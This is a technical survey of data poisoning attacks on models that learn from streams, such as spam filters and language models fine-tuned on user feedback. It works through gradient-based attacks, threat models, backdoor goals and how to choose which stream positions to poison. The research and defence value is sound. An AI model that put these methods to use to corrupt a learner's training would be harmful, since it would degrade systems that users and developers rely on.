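# Poisoning attacks on online learners: gradient attacks, model predictive control and reinforcement learning

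## What does it mean to poison a learner that trains on a stream?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model makes errors that suit the attacker. In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises an input to get past a model without changing the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. In the 2008 work, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. They also demonstrated a narrower attack that kept a victim from receiving particular emails.

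Most research since then has assumed that the learner holds its whole dataset before training begins, as Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) observed in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. An online learner instead updates its model after every example or small batch, and normally uses each example once, in order of arrival. Malware detectors, recommender systems and tools that predict share prices can all learn this way. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, add language models that developers keep fine-tuning on feedback from users, some of whom may be hostile. Anyone who can write to such a stream can influence the model while it is still learning.

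### A filter that learns from each message

The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses a spam filter as one of its examples. A vector $x$ records the words in a message, and the model $\theta$ holds one weight for each word. The filter multiplies each entry of $x$ by the matching weight and adds up the results to get $\theta \cdot x$. It classifies the message as spam if this total is positive and as legitimate if it is negative. When the user confirms or corrects the verdict, the filter receives a label $y$, which is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ otherwise, and adjusts its weights.

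The standard rule for the adjustment is online gradient descent. The learner moves its model a small step against the gradient of its loss on the newest example:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows with the model's error. Logistic regression uses the loss $\log(1+\exp(-y\,\theta\cdot x))$, and working out its gradient gives

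$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{y_t\,x_t}{1+\exp(y_t\,\theta_t\cdot x_t)}.$$

So the words in a message gain weight if the label is spam and lose weight if it is not. The denominator keeps the step small when the model already classifies the message correctly by a wide margin. Many learners also add a regulariser, a penalty $\frac{r}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ that shrinks every weight by multiplying it by $1-\eta r$ at each update. Many also reduce the step size over time.

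For example, suppose the word "prize" has weight 1 and the step size is 0.1, with no regulariser. A correctly labelled spam message that contains only this word raises the weight to about 1.03. The same message with a false label lowers it to about 0.93. The false label moves the weight 2.7 times as far because the model already leans towards spam, so its error on the false label is larger. If the filter counts repetitions and the falsely labelled message contains the word ten times, that one update takes the weight from 1 to almost exactly 0, and "prize" no longer counts as a sign of spam.

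Online learning theory has long allowed an adversary to choose the data, but its usual guarantee concerns regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A spam filter with low regret does nearly as well as the best fixed filter *for the stream it received*. If a spammer wrote part of that stream, the best fixed filter for it may be a poor filter for honest mail, so low regret gives little assurance that the learner will handle honest mail well.

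### What changes when the data arrive in order

A learner with a fixed dataset looks for the model with the lowest total loss over all the examples, and shuffling the examples does not change which model that is. With online gradient descent, the order does matter. In the example above, the honest message followed by the tenfold false one leaves "prize" with a weight of about 0.03, while the reverse order leaves 0.05. Wang and Chaudhuri concluded that a changed example affects every later model, so the attacker has to use the chain rule to trace its influence through all the updates that follow. They also concluded that some positions in the stream may be worth far more to the attacker than others.

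On a live stream, the attacker can also fit each poisoned batch to the model's current state. With a fixed dataset, as Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, the attacker has to prepare the poison before training starts and can't intervene afterwards, when the learner usually feeds it in at random. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, regard the ability to adapt as the reason online poisoning may be the more severe threat. Bose and colleagues call an attacker who prepares the poison in advance static and one who adapts it during training dynamic.

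Work on streams started late. Burkard and Lagesse (2017), in *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*, studied a targeted attack on a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. As Wang and Chaudhuri describe it, the attack makes the final classifier misclassify one input that the attacker chose beforehand. Burkard and Lagesse also checked how the attack affects the usual performance measures, and proposed a new measure for detecting it. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, proposed treating the learner as a system to be controlled. The model is the state of the system, each training item is a control input, and the update rule determines how the state changes. The attacker tries to minimize both the effort of altering the data and the shortfall from the intended harm. Poisoning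 a fixed dataset is then a control problem with a single step, which control theorists have not studied much, while poisoning a stream is a classic problem with many steps. Zhu conceded that this view alone does not yield efficient attacks, because the way a learner changes is usually complex and the attacker may not fully know it.

### What the attacker may change, and what it wants

A threat model specifies the attacker's abilities, goals and knowledge. The papers on poisoning learners that train on streams differ on all three, so their results are hard to compare.

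Attacks differ in which part of the data the attacker can change. Wang and Chaudhuri let the attacker alter the features of an example, here the words of the message, but not its label. This restriction does not weaken the attack on their linear classifier, because the update depends on $x$ and $y$ only through their product. The example $(-x, -y)$ therefore has the same effect as $(x, y)$, provided the learner accepts both, as theirs does. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) let the attacker change only labels, moving each one from its true value towards the value the attacker wants. This takes less computing than altering an input with many features. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) lets the attacker insert whole new examples. In practice, a spammer writes the message but the recipient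 labels it, a restriction that NIST classifies as "clean-label" poisoning. A dishonest user of the filter can change labels but not other people's messages.

The limits on quantity vary just as much. In Wang and Chaudhuri's set-up the attacker may change at most $K$ of the $T$ examples in the stream, at any positions. Wang and colleagues also study a weaker attacker who can insert examples only at positions fixed in advance, as when a learner draws on a compromised source at set times. Zhang and colleagues allow a change to every example but put a price on it. At each step their attacker pays

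$$\lambda\, g_{\text{goal}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{pert}}(z_t, a_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the clean example and $a_t$ the version that the attacker sends on. The goal cost measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, the perturbation cost measures how much the attacker changed the data, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the goal. Bose and colleagues instead give each arriving example a fixed probability of being the attacker's.

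These budgets are hard to convert into one another, or into the percentages used for fixed datasets. In an example from Pang and colleagues, the model makes forty clean passes over the data, and then an attacker poisons every item in the next two. The poisoned items make up less than 5% of everything the model received, which makes the attack look modest, even though the attacker controlled the entire stream during those two passes.

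Zhang and colleagues list a few aims that the cost can express. The attacker may want to drive the learner to a particular target model $\theta^\dagger$, in which case the goal cost is the distance $\|\theta_t-\theta^\dagger\|$. It may only want to push the learner away from a good model, which raises the error in general. Or it may want particular behaviour on chosen examples, such as a filter that works well except that it blocks mail from one company. Zhang and colleagues call this last aim a backdoor attack. NIST reserves that term for attacks that also plant a pattern which the attacker later adds to inputs. It classes errors on a few chosen inputs as targeted poisoning.

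The timing of the harm divides the attacks again. Write $f(\theta)$ for the harm that a model does, for instance its error rate on honest mail. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two objectives:

$$\text{semi-online: } \max f(\theta_T), \qquad\qquad \text{fully-online: } \max \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t).$$

Under the semi-online objective, the attacker cares only about the model at the end of the stream. This applies when a company trains a mail filter on a year of messages and then ships it unchanged. The fully-online objective adds up the harm done by the model at every step, which suits a filter that sorts mail every day while it learns. An attack that ruins the filter with the very last message succeeds completely under the semi-online objective but does almost no harm under the fully-online one.

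Later work uses variants of the fully-online sum. Zhang and colleagues and Margiotta and colleagues minimise a sum that weights each step slightly less than the one before, by a factor of 0.99 or 0.995 in their experiments, and Bose and colleagues use the long-run average harm. Wang and colleagues use the names "semi-online" and "fully-online" to describe the attacker's knowledge and access as well as its objective, which can cause confusion. Their semi-online attacker knows the whole stream and can insert examples anywhere, while their fully-online attacker knows only the past and is limited to fixed positions. Comparing the two therefore changes knowledge, access and objective at once. It is clearer to use the names only for the objective and to state knowledge and access separately.

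Finally, the learner can check its inputs, and the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the examples that pass. Wang and Chaudhuri require every feature to lie between $-1$ and $1$, and their learner moves any example outside this set to the nearest point inside it. In Wang and colleagues' version, the learner discards such examples. In both cases, the attacker gains nothing by sending examples from outside $\mathcal{F}$, so the search for an attack can stay within it.

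In the spam example, even a crude check slows the attack, though it doesn't stop it. With a cap of 1 on each feature, a message that repeats "prize" ten times counts as if it contained the word once, and lowers the weight by 0.07 instead of 1. The attacker now needs sixteen such messages in a row to bring the weight within 0.01 of zero, and more if honest messages about prizes arrive in between. Stricter filters shrink $\mathcal{F}$ further, but may also reject honest examples.

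### What the attacker knows

It matters what the attacker knows about both the learner and the data still to come. The usual labels cover only knowledge of the learner. A white-box attacker knows its model and update rule fully, a grey-box attacker knows them partly, and a black-box attacker doesn't know them at all. An attacker who knows the entire future stream is called clairvoyant.

| Level | Knowledge of the learner | Knowledge of the data | Attackers |
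|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant white-box | Model and update rule | The whole stream, in order | Burkard and Lagesse; Wang and Chaudhuri; the semi-online attacker of Wang and colleagues; the best-case comparisons in Zhang and colleagues and Margiotta and colleagues |
| White-box with partial foresight | Model and update rule | The current batch and the later batch that is to do the damage | Pang and colleagues |
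| White-box without foresight | Model and update rule | Examples so far, sometimes with a sample from before the attack | The fully-online attacker of Wang and colleagues; the planning attacker of Zhang and colleagues; the greedy attacker of Margiotta and colleagues |
| Grey-box | Current model, but no formula for its updates | Examples so far, or a sample from before the attack | The reinforcement-learning attackers of Zhang and colleagues and Margiotta and colleagues |
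| Black-box | Neither model nor update rule | Varies | None of these |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Bose and colleagues cite Wang and Chaudhuri as an example of a dynamic attack, one that responds to the learner as it trains. Margiotta and colleagues counter, in effect, that knowing the full stream turns the online problem back into an offline one. Their argument is stronger. If the attacker knows every future example and the update rule is deterministic, it can compute every future model in advance and learns nothing new by watching the learner. Adapting helps only when the attacker starts out uncertain about something.

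The reinforcement-learning attack of Zhang and colleagues is also hard to classify. It is grey-box by the definitions above, because the rule it learns takes the learner's current weights as an input, and an outsider to a spam filter would not normally have those. Zhang and colleagues say it applies to the black-box setting because it needs no formula for the learner's update.

Most entries in the table thus assume an attacker with a great deal of inside knowledge. Wang and Chaudhuri defend this assumption by arguing that secrecy is a poor basis for security and that attackers can often reconstruct a model's parameters from outside. NIST similarly says that white-box attacks test a system against the worst case, but it considers black-box attacks the most practical. The assumption is useful for studying how badly a learner could fail, but less useful for estimating what an ordinary spammer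 could achieve. Early work offered little evidence on the second question. In 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of only one attack for the general black-box setting, and they judged its methods computationally inefficient.

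## How does an attacker compute the effect of one changed example?

An attacker who knows the whole stream and the learner's update rule can privately rerun the training with a change and see what model results. Testing every change this way would take far too long, because a stream may hold hundreds of examples with dozens of features each. Wang and Chaudhuri instead simulate the learner once and use gradients to compute the effect of a small change to any feature of any example.

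They write the semi-online attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{S\in\mathcal{F}^T} f(\theta_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S\setminus S_{\text{clean}}|\le K,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_t,x_t,y_t)+r\,\theta_t\big).$$

Here $S$ is the stream that the attacker sends to the learner and $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the original. The first constraint lets the two streams differ in at most $K$ examples. The second is the learner's update rule, which determines the final model once the attacker has chosen the stream. For the fully-online attack, $\sum_t f(\theta_t)$ replaces $f(\theta_T)$. The attacker uses the same gradients to decide which examples to change and how to change them.

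### Why the shortcut for fixed datasets fails

Attacks on fixed datasets can use a simpler calculation. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses gradient ascent to raise a classifier's test error, repeatedly moving a poisoned point in the direction that increases the error fastest. It computes the gradient from properties of the classifier's optimal solution. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) applies the same principle to a broader family of learners, including logistic and linear regression.

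The principle is that the gradient of the training loss is zero at its minimum. Let $L$ be the total training loss, $\hat\theta$ the model that minimises it, and $x$ one poisoned input. If the attacker changes $x$ slightly, the minimum moves to a new model where the gradient is zero again. The direct effect of $x$ on the gradient and the effect of the model's move must therefore cancel:

$$\frac{\partial \nabla_\theta L}{\partial x}+\nabla^2_\theta L\;\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial x}=0.$$

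Solving this for $\partial\hat\theta/\partial x$ shows how the trained model changes with the poison. The attacker needs only the final model, not the training steps that led to it.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) points out that the equation requires the learner to have solved its training problem almost exactly. Neural networks rarely meet that condition. An online learner isn't trained to convergence at all, since it takes one step per example and stops when the stream ends. The gradient of the total loss is generally not zero at $\theta_T$, so the equation does not hold there. The attacker has to differentiate through the sequence of updates instead.

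### Choosing a goal with a useful slope

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the filter's error rate. The error rate is poorly suited to gradient ascent because it changes only when a message crosses from one class to the other, so its gradient with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. The attacker also can't compute the true error rate, which depends on the unknown distribution of future mail. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker therefore uses the logistic loss, which changes smoothly with the weights, and measures it on a separate validation set of correctly labelled examples.

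One problem with maximising that loss is that, as Wang and Chaudhuri note, it has local maxima at constant classifiers, which give every input the same label. This happens because the logistic loss keeps growing as a wrong answer becomes more confident. For example, if the validation set has one spam and one honest message, a filter that confidently calls both spam might have margins $y\,\theta\cdot x$ of 5 and $-5$, where a negative margin means the filter is wrong. Its total loss is 5.01, nearly all of it from the honest message. A filter that gets both slightly wrong, with margins of $-1$ and $-1$, has a loss of only 2.63. An attacker who maximises the loss would therefore choose the first filter, although it makes half as many errors.

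Their remedy, label inversion, is to flip every label in the validation set and *minimise* the loss on the result. The attacker then maximises

$$F(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in V}\log\big(1+\exp(y\,\theta\cdot x)\big),$$

where $V$ is the validation set with its original labels. The filter that gets both messages wrong now scores $-0.63$ and the constant one $-5.01$, so the ranking matches the attacker's aim. There is a more general reason to prefer this goal. The logistic loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of the model, so maximising it drives the attacker towards whichever edge of the reachable models it happens to be near. The inverted goal is an upside-down bowl, which has no inferior peaks. That holds only when $F$ is viewed as a function of the model. Viewed as a function of the stream, it can still have several peaks, because the final model depends on the inputs in a complicated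 way.

Wang and Chaudhuri present label inversion as new, but Muñoz-González and colleagues had used the same formula a year earlier for a different purpose. They gave validation examples the wrong labels they wanted the model to predict, then minimised the loss on those labels. In one test on handwritten digits, they relabelled eights as threes. Adding less than 4% of poisoned points to a fixed training set raised the error rate on eights from about 20% to 50%. With two classes and every label swapped, their objective is the same as label inversion.

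### Following a change through the later updates

A label can only be $+1$ or $-1$, so the attacker can't take a gradient with respect to it. But $(x,y)$ and $(-x,-y)$ have the same effect on the learner, so Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can keep every label fixed and search over the features alone.

The chain rule multiplies the effect of the features $x_i$ on the next model by the effect of each later model on the one after it:

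$$\frac{\partial F(\theta_T)}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_T}\;\frac{\partial\theta_T}{\partial\theta_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial\theta_{i+2}}{\partial\theta_{i+1}}\;\frac{\partial\theta_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}.$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the example on the model that the learner produces from it. Each factor in the middle shows how one later update passes on a small difference in the model. For logistic regression, with $m_t=y_t\,\theta_t\cdot x_t$ and $s_t=e^{m_t}/(1+e^{m_t})^2$, the two kinds of factor are

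$$\frac{\partial\theta_{t+1}}{\partial\theta_t}=(1-\eta_t r)\,I-\eta_t s_t\,x_tx_t^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial\theta_{t+1}}{\partial x_t}=\eta_t\Big(\frac{y_t}{1+e^{m_t}}\,I-s_t\,x_t\theta_t^{\top}\Big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. (Wang and Chaudhuri's appendix prints $2\eta_t r$ in the first formula, which does not match the penalty $\frac r2\|\theta\|^2$ that they use elsewhere.)

Computing each product from scratch would repeat most of the work, because the gradients for neighbouring examples begin with the same factors. The attacker can work backwards from the end of the stream and keep the shared part in a vector $v_t$, which measures how sensitive the goal is to the model at time $t$:

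$$v_T=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_T},\qquad v_t=v_{t+1}\frac{\partial\theta_{t+1}}{\partial\theta_t},\qquad \frac{\partial F(\theta_T)}{\partial x_t}=v_{t+1}\frac{\partial\theta_{t+1}}{\partial x_t}.$$

Each step of the backward pass multiplies a vector of length $d$, the number of features, by a $d\times d$ matrix, so computing all the gradients takes time proportional to $Td^2$. Wang and Chaudhuri use streams of 400 examples and compress their images to 50 features, so the pass takes about a million multiplications. Running a separate pass for each example would take about 200 times as many. For the fully-online objective, the attacker can use the same backward pass and add the gradient of $F(\theta_t)$ to $v_t$ at each model. Wang and Chaudhuri save time by adding this gradient only at every tenth model.

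The factor $d^2$ can be avoided too. In the logistic formulas, each matrix is a multiple of the identity plus a product of two vectors, so multiplying a vector by it takes only about $d$ operations. For neural networks, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, avoid forming the full matrix by computing its product with a vector directly. They derived the same chain of factors to find and remove harmful training examples, starting from the case where the learner uses each example once.

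This backward pass is backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, with the learner's updates in place of the network's layers. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, say the calculation has the same structure as backpropagation through time, the version for networks that process sequences. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, had already used it to adjust training data. They started with ten blank images and changed the pixels until a model trained on those images did well on handwritten digits. An attacker uses the same gradient but changes the training data to make the model do worse.

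The backward pass needs every intermediate model, and storing them all becomes impractical for large networks. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) store a few and rerun parts of training to recover the rest. They computed exact gradients this way for models with billions of parameters over thousands of training steps.

### A stream of three examples

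A learner with a single weight shows the whole calculation. Let the loss be $\frac12(\theta x-y)^2$ and the step size 0.5, with no regulariser, so that

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-0.5\,x_t(\theta_t x_t-y_t).$$

The learner starts at 0 and receives three examples, each with $x=1$ and $y=1$. Every update halves the distance to 1, so the model goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

Differentiating the update with respect to the input gives the example's direct effect on the model, $-0.5(2\theta_t x_t-y_t)$. Differentiating with respect to the model gives $1-0.5x_t^2=0.5$, so each later update halves any difference the attacker introduced. The derivative of the final model with respect to the input is therefore the direct effect multiplied by 0.5 for each later update.

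| Changed example | Model before it | Direct effect | Share that survives | Derivative of final model | Predicted final model if $x=1.2$ | Actual final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.87 |
| Third | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.825 | 0.81 |

The examples are identical, but raising the first input raises the final model and raising the third lowers it. A larger input makes the learner take a larger step for a given error, but it also raises the prediction $\theta x$, which reduces the error. The first effect is larger when the model is near 0, the second is larger when it is near 1, and they cancel at 0.5.

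The shortcut for fixed datasets gives a different answer. The model that minimises the total loss on these examples is 1, and its derivative with respect to each of the three inputs is $-1/3$. An attacker who relied on this would get the wrong sign for the first example and would treat all three as having the same effect.

In the table, the gradient's prediction for the third example is off by 0.015 because the gradient describes a straight line and the true effect is curved. With a change of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the error would be a hundred times smaller. *MAGIC* (2025), a method for predicting how a model would change if some of its training data were missing, is also more accurate for smaller changes. On deep networks, its predictions are almost exact when 1% of the data is removed and less accurate when 20% is removed.

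Attackers can cope with curvature by making small changes and recomputing the gradient after each one. Wang and Chaudhuri do this, moving any input that leaves the feasible set back to the nearest point inside it. But small steps can miss a much better attack. Suppose the learner in the example accepts only inputs between $-1$ and $1$, and the attacker wants to lower the final model by changing the third input. Following the gradient would push the input above 1, which the learner does not allow, and lowering the input a little raises the final model. The search therefore stops where it started, with a final model of 0.875, even though an input of $-1$ would lower it to $-0.125$. By the sign symmetry, changing the input to $-1$ is the same as flipping the third label. Keeping the labels fixed thus rules out no attack in principle, but gradient ascent may fail to find the best one. Muñoz-González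 and colleagues start their search from training points with flipped labels, which in this example would lead straight to the better attack.

### What the calculation assumes

The learner's updates must be differentiable, so for gradient descent the loss must be twice differentiable. In practice, the gradients must also stay stable over many updates. Regularised logistic regression is well suited to this because, with small steps, each update shrinks the differences left by earlier ones. With Wang and Chaudhuri's constant step size of 0.005 and $r=0.4$, the regulariser alone reduces the first example's effect to 45% of its original size by the end of a 400-example stream.

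In a deep network, the differences can grow instead. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, computed gradients through the training of a language model with 86 million parameters. The gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$ over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the results overflowed. Capping the growth removed the overflow, but the resulting predictions of the effect of removing certain training data were barely better than chance. Over windows of 100 steps on a model with 152 million parameters, the predictions closely matched actual retraining. Predictions can also become less accurate when the learner takes larger steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples from the training of a small image classifier. The rank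 correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.21 when they made the learning rate a hundred times larger.

Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that gradients through ordinary deep training are often infinite or useless, so they computed their poison on a network modified to respond more smoothly. Changing 2.5% of a fixed set of training images cut that network's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same images cut an unmodified network's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, so an attacker does not always need exact gradients for the network under attack.

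The need to know the future is harder to avoid. The backward pass starts from the final model, so the attacker can't begin it without knowing the starting model, every step size and the last example. Franceschi and colleagues also describe a forward version, which updates the derivatives as training proceeds. This suits an endless stream, but the computation grows with the number of inputs. An attacker could use it to find how past changes have affected the current model, but the effect of a current change on later models still depends on examples that have not yet arrived.

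## Which positions in the stream are worth attacking?

The backward pass gives the attacker the effect of a small change to any example, but the attacker may change only $K$ examples and must choose which. In a stream of 400 examples with $K=40$, there are about $10^{55}$ possible sets of positions. The attacker would also have to search for the best features for each set, so trying every set is infeasible. Wang and Chaudhuri proposed three ways to narrow the search and recorded which positions each one tended to select.

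### Three ways to narrow the search

In the Incremental attack, the attacker simulates the learner, computes the gradient for every example and picks the example with the largest gradient. It moves that example a small step along its gradient, then repeats the process. It can pick the same example many times. The attacker stops after changing $K$ different examples or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

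This is slow because every small step needs a new simulation and backward pass. It can also miss an example that would do great harm only after a large change. An example counts against the budget as soon as it has changed at all, so the attacker may run out of budget with some examples barely changed.

The Interval attack considers only blocks of $K$ consecutive examples, of which there are 361 when $T=400$ and $K=40$. For each block, the attacker starts from the clean stream and optimizes all $K$ examples together by gradient ascent, then keeps the block that gave the best result. To save time, the attacker can skip some blocks.

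A single block mostly harms the models that come soon after it, which is a drawback under the fully-online objective. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore designed the Teach-and-Reinforce attack. The attacker changes a block at the start of the stream to teach the learner a bad model, then changes evenly spaced examples in the rest of the stream to keep the model bad. A fraction $\alpha$ of the budget goes to the opening block. The attacker tries $\alpha = 0$, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and keeps the best. With $K=40$, $\alpha=0.5$ means changing the first 20 examples and then every 19th one, while $\alpha=0$ means changing every tenth example. The attacker compares only four sets of positions, none of them concentrated at the end of the stream.

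### How the step size affects the value of a position

A model with one weight shows why position matters. Suppose the loss on each example is a parabola with curvature $h$, and the attacker shifts the gradient at step $i$ by one unit. The next model moves by $\eta_i$, and each later update multiplies the difference by $1-\eta_t h$. The influence of example $i$ on the final model is therefore

$$\eta_i\prod_{t=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_t h).$$

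This is a one-dimensional version of the product that Hara and colleagues used to estimate the effect of removing an example. The shrink factors give late examples more influence, because fewer updates follow them, but a falling step size has the opposite effect, because the learner moves further in response to early examples.

Wang and Chaudhuri tested a constant step size, a slowly decaying one and a rapidly decaying one. The table shows the formula's results for the values they used on their image data, with 400 examples. Its last two columns give the total influence of the best block of 40 consecutive examples.

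| Step size | First or last example, $h=0.4$ | First or last example, $h=2$ | Best block, $h=0.4$ | Best block, $h=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, $0.005$ | Last counts 2.2 times as much | Last counts 55 times as much | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Slow decay, $0.1/\sqrt t$ | First counts 4.4 times as much | Last counts about 100 times as much | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Fast decay, $0.1/(0.4t)$ | First counts about 230 times as much | First counts 23 times as much | 0.70 | 0.14 |

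These figures only illustrate the principle, and they depend heavily on $h$. With slow decay, the last example becomes more influential than the first when $h$ rises above about 0.8. With fast decay, this happens above $h=4$. At $h=4$, the learner's model is the plain average of the models that would best fit each example, so every position has the same influence.

A real model has many weights, and the curvature differs between directions. In Wang and Chaudhuri's logistic regression, the regulariser alone gives a curvature of 0.4 in every direction. Each honest example adds curvature only along its own features. In a spam filter, honest messages keep correcting the weight of a common word, so an early attack on that weight soon fades. The weight of a rare word changes little between attacks, apart from slow shrinkage from the regulariser. If the step size decays slowly, the attacker may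 do best to poison the rare word early and the common word late.

### The 2018 experiments

Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on four classification tasks. One used synthetic points from a mixture of two-dimensional Gaussian distributions, and another used Spambase, a public collection of emails described by numerical features. The third used MNIST images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and the fourth used Fashion-MNIST images of sandals and boots.

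The learner started from a classifier trained on separate clean data, so the attacker had to degrade a good model. On a clean stream, the learner's test accuracy stayed above 90% under every step-size schedule. Wang and Chaudhuri averaged their results over eight runs and published them as curves of accuracy against the fraction of examples changed, so rankings can be read from them more reliably than exact figures.

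Wang and Chaudhuri compared their attacks with two simpler ones. The Offline attacker generated $K$ poisoned points using Biggio and colleagues' method for fixed datasets, then put them at random positions in the stream. The Label Flip attacker reversed the labels of $K$ examples at the start, at the end or at random positions, and they reported whichever placement did best.

Overall, the Incremental and Interval attacks were the most effective under the semi-online objective, and Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective under the fully-online objective. The best of the three did more damage than either baseline. All three were highly effective except on the synthetic data, and they did more damage with fast decay than with the other schedules.

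The next table shows where the attackers made most of their changes. For Teach-and-Reinforce, it gives the value of $\alpha$ they chose most often.

| Attack and objective | Fast decay | Constant | Slow decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, semi-online | Start | End | End |
| Incremental, fully-online | Start | Start, or spread out on image data | Start, or spread out on image data |
| Interval, semi-online | Start | End | End |
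| Interval, fully-online | Start | Start | Start |
| Teach-and-Reinforce, semi-online | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Teach-and-Reinforce, fully-online | 0.75 | 0.25 on image data, 0.75 on the rest | 0 on image data, 0.75 on the rest |

"Start" and "End" are rough descriptions. Wang and Chaudhuri recorded the Interval positions using blocks of 40 examples on the image data, 80 on Spambase and 160 on the synthetic data, where a single block covers two fifths of the stream.

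Under the semi-online objective, the Incremental and Interval positions match the one-weight calculation for any curvature between about 0.8 and 4. On Spambase, the fast-decay steps were twice as large, which lowers the upper limit to 2.

The calculation also suggests why fast decay was the most vulnerable schedule. At $h=2$, the best block of 40 has about the same influence under all three schedules. At $h=0.4$, its influence under fast decay is more than twice that under slow decay and nearly four times that under a constant step. The extra damage may therefore come from directions that honest examples seldom correct. Wang and Chaudhuri give a similar explanation, that under fast decay the models depend critically on a few initial points.

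The comparison with the baselines is weaker evidence that choosing positions well is what matters. The Offline attacker differs from the others in both how it computes the poison and where it puts it. The Label Flip attacker can choose a good position but doesn't change the features, while the gradient-based attackers can push every feature to its limit of $\pm1$ and so cause a larger update.

A fairer comparison is with Teach-and-Reinforce at $\alpha=0$, which uses the same gradients at evenly spaced positions. Teach-and-Reinforce chose this split most often for the final model under constant and slowly decaying step sizes. The Incremental and Interval attacks, which concentrated on the end of the stream, generally did better, so position does seem to have mattered.

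### Why one block is not enough for the whole stream

When only the final model counts, a few positions can matter much more than the rest. In the one-weight example with $h=2$ and a constant step, the last 40 examples make up 10% of the stream but have 34% of the total influence on the final model. An attacker who searches only near the end therefore loses little. Wang and Chaudhuri likewise concluded that, for the semi-online objective, an attacker could narrow the search, because the positions they found were highly concentrated.

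For the fully-online objective, the influence of an example is the sum of its effects on every later model. The first example now has about 98 times the influence of the last, because it affects 400 models and the last affects only one. But the 200th example, in the middle of the stream, still has 88% of the influence of the first. Many different sets of positions would give the attacker similar results, so there is no obvious small region to search.

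Adding up influences also overstates the damage an opening block can do. With the same step size and curvature, the damage from a burst of poison halves every 69 examples, so a filter ruined in the first 40 messages may be working again by the middle of the year's mail. Pushing the weights twice as far at the start also doesn't double the number of errors, because a message the filter already misclassifies can't add another error. The attacker does better to save some changes for later, which is the purpose of the reinforcing examples.

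Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that the semi-online setting may be easier to attack than the fully-online one. Part of the difference comes from how they measure success. The fully-online score includes models from before the attacker has had time to do much harm, while the semi-online attacker can use the whole stream to prepare for a single test.

All three attacks also require a clairvoyant attacker. In their 2019 study of defences, Wang and colleagues objected that existing fully-online attacks either had this requirement or needed too much computation on long streams and high-dimensional data.

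An attacker that can't see future examples can instead decide whether to use part of its budget as each example arrives. *Learning to Attack* (2026) does this against contextual bandits, learners that choose an action for each example and learn from the reward. The attacker scores each example by the attack's chance of success, its likely impact and how hard it would be to detect. It attacks only if the score exceeds a threshold that depends on the remaining budget. The score gives more weight to impact when plenty of budget remains and to stealth when little is left.

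### Positions in larger models

In neural networks, influence can fall and then rise again along the stream. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) used a similar product of later updates to estimate the influence of training data on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. They found that influence was very high for a brief period at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. They divided each score by the learning rate, so this pattern excludes the direct effect of the step size.

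They attribute the early peak to the large gradients of an untrained model, which shrink quickly during training. The learner in the 2018 experiments started with a trained classifier, so it had no such phase. They also found that an example loses the most influence when similar examples follow it, as the common-word example suggests.

As a check, they trained the model using selected data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. It performed almost as well as one trained on selected data throughout. This supports their estimate of which periods matter, but the data was selected to improve the model, and a poisoner might benefit from attacking in different periods.

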